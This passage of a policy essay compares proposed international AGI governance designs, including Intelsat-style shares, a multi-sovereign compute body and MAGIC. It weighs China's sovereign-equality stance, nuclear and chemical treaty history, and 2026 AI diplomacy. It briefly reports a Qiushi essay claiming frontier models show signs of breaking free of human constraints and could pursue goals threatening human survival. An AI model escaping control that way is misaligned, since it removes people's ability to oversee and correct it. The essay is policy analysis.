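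A newer plan, which gives exact shares, is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, described the model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) and developed it into a tentative proposal with a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later.

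This "Intelsat for AGI" would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the AI. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would have access to kill switches and hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that nobody could use the weights without the consent of two thirds of the founders. Countries outside the project would need its permission to train a model above 10^27 FLOP. Those that complied would get cheap access to some of its models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. The project would exclude those that did not comply from all trade related to AI.

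Another 2026 proposal, for a "multi-sovereign" compute body, focuses more on letting members stop the work. A coalition open to all, perhaps started by France, Britain and the EU, would gather most frontier computing power in a few remote sites. Its executive would have strong powers, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed those industries for six countries after the Second World War. But a minority of around 30% of members could switch the computers off, and a state that considered the body itself a threat could bomb the sites as a last resort. Over time, countries would get quotas of computing power based on their population and needs.

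| Design | Who belongs | Who decides | Where the computers are | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly described by Emery-Xu and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified, but major powers might hold keys | Possibly a site that major powers could easily attack | All nations, subject to rules |
| MAGIC | Any country that accepts the limit on training | Not specified | One secure site in a neutral country | All members |
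| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others that buy shares | Shareholding countries, with 52% of votes for the United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Shareholders, with 10% reserved for countries that comply |
| Multi-sovereign body | An open coalition | A strong executive, which a minority can stop | A few remote sites | Members, by population and need |

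### The tiers inside the body

Under a monopoly, every state gives up building frontier AI on its own, but the states that control the joint body can still build it through that body. If a few countries have most of the votes, only they regain, as a group, the ability that every state gave up.

Intelsat for AGI proposes a body in which the United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and complying countries 10%. Investors could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

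The nine founders together have 67% of the shares, just over two thirds, so they could pass any major decision even if every other country voted against it. The United States could block anything by itself, but China could not, even if it bought the whole 23%. Any four of the other founders could also block a major decision if they all refused, because it needs six founders and only five would be left.

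That check would weaken if companies bought the 23% and the rules counted only voting shares. The American share would then rise to 52/77, or 67.5%, and the United States could meet the two-thirds threshold alone. Under Forethought's summary of the plan, it would still need five other founders, but the attached draft treaty omits that condition.

Kenya would have almost no influence. Half of the 10% reserve is split equally among complying countries, and the other half is divided among them by population. If about 190 countries complied, Kenya would get roughly 0.06% of the shares, less than a tenth of its share of the world's people. It would pay nothing for them, so financially this is a better offer than the NPT made. Board seats are reserved for countries that have put in more than 1% of the investment, so Kenya would not get one.

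Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project that the United States would run from day to day, with other countries having real influence over a few important decisions. Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to avoid control by one country. The arrangement would still be a tiered treaty, with shares instead of a cut-off date separating the tiers. Countries could at least renegotiate it when it expired, in 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever came first.

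If 190 countries joined the multi-sovereign body with one vote each, 57 of them, slightly more than the membership of the African Union, could switch off the world's most advanced computers. Kenya would have real power, unlike in the earlier designs, but hospitals and companies everywhere would depend on computers that a minority of countries could threaten to shut down for unrelated reasons.

MAGIC has a less visible upper tier. Hausenloy and colleagues want participation to be broad in the limit on training but narrow in the most advanced research. The consortium would vet its findings before sharing them, even with members. A country whose scientists failed the security checks would have to trust what the other countries told it.

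Soviet officials distrusted the Atomic Development Authority for similar reasons. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, expected any such organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state or group of states could capture an AI monopoly and exclude others from its benefits, and expect developing countries to be wary of it. They take some comfort from the 1946 plan, in which a scientific agency would have had no means of delivering a warhead. An AI agency would be more dangerous, because a sufficiently capable system could attack computer networks or manipulate people without a separate means of delivery.

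### What a monopoly would and would not prevent

A monopoly that included both the United States and China would end the race between them and largely remove the danger described in race models, because a single project has no rival to overtake. Member countries would probably still compete within the body over who supplied the director, hosted the next data centre or wrote the model's instructions, but that would be safer than competing on speed.

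A monopoly without China would leave a race between two blocs. Forethought accepts that its plan is less likely to include China than a UN-led project would be, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought's project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead that it could pause without losing its lead. Forethought would accept earlier AGI in return for the ability to pause, but a rival government might see only the larger runs and not the reason for them.

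The same tension affects any monopoly that relies on its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a pooled project could get so far ahead that nobody would bother to cheat. But the lead would shrink whenever the body paused for safety. If algorithms keep improving at the current pace, an outsider with a hundredth of the body's computing power could match its last model in a little over four years. If MAGIC had to wait longer than that for a safety breakthrough, it would need enforcement as strict as a ban's.

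Inspection might be easier, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants argued. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect inspectors to track chips without examining each country's training runs, because no country could lawfully have enough chips for a dangerous one. But this advantage comes from taking large clusters away from states, which an equal ban could also do. The ban would be slightly simpler to police, since it would not need an exception for one laboratory. Under either design, inspectors would have to monitor AI well below the frontier if quite modest systems could help terrorists make biological weapons.

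If nobody can control a superintelligence, as some people think, it matters little who owns it. MAGIC partly meets this objection, because it would not be allowed to build a more capable system until its researchers had proved the previous one safe. Until then, the arrangement would work much like an equal ban, except that MAGIC would run a laboratory. Scher and colleagues would also allow a cautious global project, but only at the end of their ban.

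Unlike a ban, the laboratory creates a risk that its safety research will leak. One way to make AI safer is to get the same capability from smaller, simpler models. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such a method leaked, other developers could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. They point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed what they knew to the Soviet Union.

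Intelsat for AGI offers ban advocates much less. The body it proposes would eventually build superintelligence, with tests to minimise the risk of losing control but no proof that people can keep control. Members would agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote. But the draft treaty lists deploying a model, but not training one, as a major decision. The United States could therefore start the training run that produced a superintelligence with only its own votes, as long as the run followed the safety policy. If the system was dangerous as soon as it ran, the vote on deployment would come too late.

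## Which design fits China's position on sovereign equality?

In Forethought's project, the United States would have a veto over every decision, while China would have none. Chinese officials have objected to arrangements of that kind for years. They argue that every country, whatever its size, should have the same rights in AI, and that a few countries should not write the rules for everyone else. An equal ban would treat countries alike, but it would limit the right to develop AI, which these officials claim for every country. China also has a privileged position in an unequal treaty, the NPT, which allows it and four other states to keep nuclear weapons.

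### What China has put in writing

In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023), China's foreign ministry declared that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The obvious target was the American chip controls introduced a year earlier. The ministry also recommended "tiered" management of AI, with tiers based on levels of risk rather than classes of state.

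The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) urged countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", share models and data openly, and help poorer countries build their own AI. It named the United Nations as the main channel for this work. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

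The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), which the ministry issued that September, sets out the principle behind these texts and lists AI among its priorities. It defines sovereign equality to mean that all countries run their domestic affairs without outside interference and take part in global decisions "as equals". International rules must apply "equally and uniformly", and "all discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements should be avoided". Read literally, that would rule out any tiered treaty.

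The word "developed" in a later Chinese white paper leaves some room for a tiered treaty. In June 2026, China's State Council Information Office wrote in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026) that "a select few developed nations" cannot dominate global governance. China calls itself the largest developing country, so that objection would not apply to a two-country club that included China. The same white paper supports the primary role of the UN Security Council, where China has a veto that Brazil and India do not.

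### The organisation in Shanghai

Li's proposal has become an institution, but it is not yet operating. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Twelve were Asian and ten African, according to DW, and the others included Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. China became the first to ratify the agreement when the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved it on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman told the news agency Xinhua that China was still working to make the organisation operational.

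WAICO is open to all states, but Caixin Global (2026) points out that it operates outside the UN system, which is in tension with China's insistence that the UN should lead. The foreign ministry's account of the agreement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent body that promotes cooperation and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It mentions no inspectors or limits on training. The spokesman said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and building their skills. So WAICO might one day distribute the benefits promised under an AI treaty, but nothing announced so far would let it enforce one.

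### China and the nuclear tiers

China attacked unequal nuclear treaties when it was outside them. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, the government denounced the test ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed a year earlier as a fraud that protected their monopoly. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and proposed a summit of all countries to agree on an equal ban that would prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons, including China's own.

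When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the Chinese press called it another fraud devised by the United States and the Soviet Union. Chinese officials still called it discriminatory in the 1980s. But the discrimination favoured China, which qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date. China joined with that status in March 1992.

China has been much less supportive of the TPNW, the equal ban that other states wrote later. It abstained in 2016 when the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on the treaty, and it stayed away from the talks. In October 2018 it joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in a statement that they would not support, sign or ratify the TPNW, which they said contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it. The 2026 white paper repeats the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and says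 that China "resolutely safeguards" the disarmament and non-proliferation regimes.

Someone who thinks the principle matters to Beijing can point to the 24 years in which China refused the privileged status the NPT offered it. China has also joined equal bans on biological and chemical weapons, and it accepts inspectors under the chemical weapons ban. A sceptic would answer that China gave up little by refusing the NPT, because it kept its weapons either way and avoided the duty not to help other countries get them. The sceptic could add that China defended the treaty's tiers after joining.

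The sceptic's argument is stronger for the period since 1992. But the TPNW is an imperfect guide to what China would do about superintelligence, because joining it would require China to dismantle its nuclear arsenal. A ban on superintelligence alone would take away nothing that China has, though a ban that also covered frontier AI would be closer to the nuclear case.

### Does Beijing fear losing control?

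Chinese leaders now talk about losing control of AI in a way they did not a few years ago. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) said AI must stay "always under human control" and called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He made a similar appeal at the White House in September while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

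Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes the July speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She discussed it in DigiChina's *Forum*, published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She warns against reading too much into the word "control", which in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same failures as AI safety researchers abroad.

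The plainest statement appeared in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone.

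*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also says that some readers take the language as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can have a looser meaning, like a burst of intelligence.

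The warning also takes up very little of the essay. It comes at the end of a paragraph on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan favours gradual, flexible cooperation and does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay's first remedy for slow regulation is more technology, including better tools for identifying risks. Supporters of a ban could quote the warning, but the essay does not propose a ban.

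China's domestic policy also favours supervision. Xi's July speech called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe noted in an interview with Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI Had a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?"), that version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework, published in September, covers both loss of control and malicious use. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from trying to build superintelligence under supervision.

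Some companies are moving in that direction. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. If officials share that view, they would see little to lose in a ban on superintelligence and little urgency in negotiating one.

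### Principle or instrument?

The harshest interpretation comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by an American defence think tank. They argue that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. It intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey, and it is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They call WAICO a "parallel-institution play" that would let Beijing set the rules. (That phrase comes from a section that, as they disclose, the AI model Claude largely wrote.)

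Any treaty would need verification to address the concern about cheating. The claim that Beijing mainly wants to slow the United States down fits the record less well. If that were its main aim, it would be expected to press for limits on training, which would restrict the leading country most. In its documents, it instead asks for open models, fewer barriers and more computing power for more countries.

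Schaefer's explanation accounts for that better. She sees WAICO as a way for China to compete with the United States over global rules and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Free Chinese models are popular abroad, and countries that build on them may come to depend on them. If so, the language of equality helps China win customers as well as votes. She would want a broader range of countries to sign before concluding that the effort was making progress.

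Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group explains the new emphasis on safety differently. In her account, officials treated the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, China has to show that it shares other countries' worries if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

Others largely take the offer at face value. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president thought WAICO could become a leading institution. Miailhe praised China's rules on AI and told Zhang that other countries know too little about them.

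Johanna Costigan of DigiChina observes that an offer of protection from exclusion matters to any country without a frontier laboratory, which is most of the world. These countries' governments can value the offer without believing that Beijing is selfless. Costigan also doubts that China would put equality ahead of its own political preferences, and finds it hard to imagine Beijing welcoming Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. A government can hold a principle sincerely and still apply it selectively, as the United States has done with free trade. It would help negotiators to know where China would stop applying sovereign equality.

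### Four designs, one principle

| Design | What China could cite for it | What China could cite against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ban on superintelligence alone | The same rule for all; AI always under human control | The equal right to develop AI |
| Equal ban that also halts frontier AI | The same rule for all | The right to develop; a frozen American lead; foreign inspectors |
| Top tier of the United States and China | Its record inside the NPT | Its opposition to exclusive groups |
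| Tier led by the United States | Nothing | Nearly everything it has published on AI |

The phrase "equal rights to develop" can support opposite conclusions about a ban. If the emphasis is on "equal", a ban is acceptable as long as it also binds the United States. If the emphasis is on "develop", a ban is unacceptable because it takes the right away from everyone, even though it treats all countries alike. India or Nigeria could quote the Chinese text against an equal ban just as easily as China could quote it against an American club.

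China's own documents already say that regulators should treat AI differently according to its risk, and that AI must remain under human control. If nobody can control superintelligence, a ban on it would apply both principles to the most dangerous category, and countries would keep their right to develop all AI below that level. This argument works for a narrow ban, but it gets weaker as the capability limit drops towards the models that hospitals and factories use.

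The low ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore be harder for China to accept, and it would also freeze the American lead. An American inspector would have to approve medium-sized training runs inside Chinese data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the sovereign right to freedom from outside interference. In return, China would get one of the two vetoes on the Executive Council. That contradicts its own principle that countries should decide "as equals", but China has been comfortable with the same contradiction at the Security Council.

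China's status as a developing country could also cause trouble. If the treaty gave poorer states money or a later deadline, as the Montreal Protocol did, other parties would ask whether the world's second AI power should qualify. The 2026 white paper offers some reassurance, since China has said it will not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations.

A tier led by the United States would conflict with both China's principles and its interests. Qing Yuan complains of repeated export controls and "club-style" small circles that bypass the UN, and blames them for the mistrust that has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. By that account, an American-led club would also make it harder to bring China into other agreements. Forethought's hope that China might join later looks optimistic, at least under the voting terms Forethought proposes.

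Only offering China a place beside the United States in a two-member top tier would test whether it is sincere about sovereign equality, because a self-interested government would accept and a principled one would refuse. Both would refuse to join an American club, so China's refusal to join one would show nothing about its sincerity. Its acceptance of a narrow equal ban would show little, because a country that is second in the AI race has selfish reasons to accept one.

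The nuclear record suggests that China would accept a place in the privileged tier of an AI treaty, probably while refusing to call it a tier. It has already agreed to a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Washington, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such talks need not give the two countries special privileges. Miailhe wants the United States and China to agree first on what neither may do, and then to bring all other countries under the same limits. The danger is that the second step never happens, as with disarmament under the NPT.

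Accepting such a privilege would do China more harm now than it did in 1992. A two-state tier would bar the other 37 founding members of WAICO from building frontier AI, months after Xi warned in Shanghai against "creating new historical injustice in AI". It would probably also require Chinese companies to stop releasing their best models openly, and those releases are much of what China has to offer these countries. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed the WAICO agreement in July and warned the United Nations about gatekeeping in September.

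## Which design could be negotiated?

Any design Beijing might accept still needs someone to write the text and persuade enough governments to sign it. Different groups of states wrote the three weapons treaties that negotiators are most likely to copy. The two superpowers drafted the NPT, a conference that included them spent years negotiating the CWC, and states without nuclear weapons wrote the TPNW on their own.

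### Two drafts that became one

In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Serious drafting began in August 1965, when the United States submitted a text to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. The Soviet Union presented its own a month later. They disagreed mainly about a nuclear fleet the United States was considering, which West Germany and other NATO allies would help to run. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to forbid it. After the United States lost interest in the fleet, the two governments settled the wording in private. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank.

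Other states then had about ten months to change the text, and they won substantial changes. The superpowers' draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, and Mexico and others got it its own article, Article VI. Italy and others wanted a limited term, and the treaty got one of 25 years instead of an unlimited duration. The right to peaceful nuclear energy became stronger. But the two articles that divide the parties into classes stayed the same, as did the cut-off date that decides which class each party belongs to.

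The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states ratified it, which they had done by March 1970. It did not need ratification by France or China, and both stayed out until 1992 even though the treaty gave them the same privileges as the other three nuclear powers.

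### The tier that negotiators removed

The CWC took much longer. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed chemical weapons since 1968, and in 1984 George H. W. Bush, then the American vice president, brought them a complete draft. Their conference had about forty members and worked by consensus, so any member could block the text.

On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. It never took effect, but it showed the other negotiators that the two largest possessors were serious. It also contained a plan for the global treaty that closely resembled the NPT. Each superpower would have cut its stocks to 500 tonnes in the treaty's first eight years. A special conference would then have decided whether enough countries had joined for the remaining stocks to be destroyed. That decision would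 have required the consent of the states that had declared their weapons early, chiefly the two superpowers.

Other countries objected that this would let a few states keep weapons that everyone else had renounced. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, Bush dropped the idea and promised to destroy all American chemical weapons once the treaty was in force. The conference finished the text in September 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris the following January. It took effect in April 1997, after 65 ratifications.

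### A treaty without the possessors

The TPNW followed what NTI describes as a decade-long campaign by non-nuclear states and civil society groups about the human consequences of nuclear weapons. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to open negotiations by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against the talks and stay away from them, and the Netherlands was the only one to take part.

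The conference could decide by vote, so no country had a veto. It needed only about four weeks of meetings, and on 7 July 2017 it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 ratifications.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists counted 73 parties in March 2025, so two states have joined in about twenty months. Nine years after the vote to adopt the treaty, it has 47 fewer parties than the number of states that voted for it.

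Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The NPT's conference in May had failed to agree on anything. In the declaration, the parties criticised "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. They also set up a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it.

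Consensus was easier to reach because all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the campaigner Melissa Parke as saying that the conference influenced them anyway. She cited Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expanded compensation for victims of its own, but neither step removes any warheads. The report also counts 46 observer states. The Arms Control Association counted 31 at the March 2025 meeting, though the two sources may have counted signatories differently.

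| | NPT | CWC | TPNW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The United States and the Soviet Union, with changes by others | About forty states, including both superpowers, by consensus | Non-nuclear states, by vote |
| Who had to ratify before it took effect | Three nuclear powers and 40 others | Any 65 states | Any 50 states |
| From first draft or first session to final text | Just under three years | More than eight years | Just over three months |
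| From there until it took effect | Under two years | More than four and a half years | Three and a half years |
| What it bound | Five states lightly, the rest strictly | Nearly every state, including the largest possessors | Only states without nuclear weapons |

All three timetables would be awkward for an AI treaty, because training methods improve about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If negotiators fixed a ceiling in their first draft and the treaty took about four and a half years to enter into force, as the NPT did, developers could then do roughly 150 times as much within that ceiling as when the talks began. The factor would be about 65 on the TPNW's timetable, and more than a million on the CWC's thirteen-year timetable if the trend lasted that long.

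Some treaties take less time. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, and it took effect that October. But they had already been talking about nuclear tests for five years, and they agreed quickly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### Four promises in one autumn

Governments said more about controlling advanced AI between September and November 2026 than in any earlier season, and it matters exactly what they promised.

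Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The call, published on the website of Finland's president, has 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa also signed, and the list remains open. The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also ask UN members to look into founding an international body that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

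That last phrase comes closest to a treaty. But if a developer crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, and the text does not suggest that anyone would have to stop. No signatory promised to do anything by a given date.

President Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly the same week, but within days he made a deal on AI with Xi Jinping. The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes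 from escalating.

The name is misleading because the two sides agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Their dialogue therefore covers chatbots and drones as well as systems that would surpass all humans. That usage will have to change before the two governments can discuss a ban, because a treaty against superintelligence, as they now use the word, would forbid all AI.

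Fewer states signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, but companies signed it too. The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. In *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by Canada's prime minister, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This language is firmer than the September call's, but each government still decides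 what its own standards require.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced a different result, saying both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, he described the rule as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is far broader. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

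The meeting lasted an hour and made no progress on the dispute over chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thinks the two governments may prefer to build trust on easier subjects, such as farm trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What could these texts become?

| Promise | Whom it covers | Design it comes closest to |
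|---|---|---|
| September call | Companies and all UN members, as a request | Licensing, or an equal ban if a threshold became a limit |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | A tiered treaty that the two would run |
| Paris declaration | Its signatories, including companies | Licensing of companies |
| Shenzhen pledge | The United States and China | An equal rule on military use |

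Paris can be traced most clearly to earlier proposals. Its common tests, published results and national authorities that enforce standards are most of what Trager and colleagues want for their licensing scheme. It lacks an international body to audit the national authorities and a penalty for countries whose authorities are lax. The September call would supply the auditing body if its institution were created. The two texts share five governments, so someone could plausibly combine them.

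The September call could also lead to an equal ban. An institution that can verify capability thresholds would already have done the hardest technical work a ban requires. Its members could later forbid crossing one of those thresholds, though that would be a much harder decision than any they had made before. Under the call, governments would also avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, which suggests setting the capability limit high.

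The dialogue between Washington and Beijing leads more naturally to tiers, because two governments that agree on how to test dangerous models will next want to keep those models away from others, though they haven't yet promised to do so. The Shenzhen pledge is different because it concerns use. Any country with an army could accept the same rule, and the TPNW's parties asked for something similar two weeks later when they called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. But a government could follow this rule and still train a superintelligence in a civilian laboratory.

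None of the four moves towards an international monopoly.

### What would Washington sign?

American policy in late 2026 is hostile to international bodies but less hostile to deals with China. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and at the White House summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration has still accepted an incident channel, an exchange of testing methods and a limit on military use, none of which slows American companies.

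An equal ban would require the United States and China to accept limits, and so would a tiered treaty with any real limits for its upper tier. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". American companies have begun to say that they should go more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also scaled back his company's development. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might pull ahead. His warning could be taken as an argument for binding both countries, but Washington has so far preferred to tighten the chip controls, as it did again three days before the Shenzhen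 meeting.

Beijing would presumably want some relief from those controls in any treaty. Bessent ruled this out for now. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence, and that American laboratories have to keep their lead.

A president who changed his mind would then need two thirds of the Senate's votes to approve a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed with 74 votes in April 1997, days before it took effect, but senators rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two years later. Even after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections of November 2026, a two-thirds majority would almost certainly need votes from both parties. A president can instead make an executive agreement, which is quicker, but the next president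 can undo it, as has happened more than once with the Paris climate agreement.

### Does a deal between two powers produce tiers?

The NPT suggests that treaties drafted by superpowers tend to set different rules for different countries. But the superpowers also started or drafted several other arms control treaties, and most of those have the same central rule for everyone.

| Treaty | How the superpowers began it | Central rule | What its sponsors kept for themselves |
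|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | They drafted it with Britain | Equal: no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | A veto for each of the three over amendments |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Separate drafts | Equal: no nuclear weapons in orbit | It could not start without the same three |
| NPT, 1968 | Identical drafts | Tiered | Their weapons, and vetoes over amendments |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | A joint draft | Equal: no nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond coastal waters | It could not start without the same three |
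| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Identical drafts | Equal | It could not start without the same three |
| CWC, 1993 | An agreement of their own during wider talks | Equal | Ten years to destroy their stocks |

In this small sample, the sponsors wrote a tier into the central rule only once, when they already had the weapon and meant to keep it. They also tried this with chemical weapons, but dropped the attempt when they no longer wanted the weapons. Where nobody had deployed what they were banning, as with bombs in orbit, they gave up little by accepting an equal rule. Their privileges are more often in the procedural rules, which determine who can veto an amendment or whose signature the treaty needs. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise combines an equal prohibition with American and Chinese vetoes.

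An equal rule can also favour the countries that write it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited the same tests for everyone, but its drafters had already carried out hundreds and could keep testing underground. China, which had not yet tested its first bomb, had some reason to call the treaty a fraud.

This record suggests that a deal between the United States and China would probably treat everyone alike if it covered only superintelligence, which neither has, and would probably create tiers if it also covered frontier AI, which both have. But the comparison with orbital bombs is imperfect because the leading companies want superintelligence very much, while generals had little desire for nuclear weapons in orbit, which would have been expensive and less accurate than ground-based missiles. The table also includes only treaties that succeeded, and the superpowers may have chosen subjects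 on which they had little to lose.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

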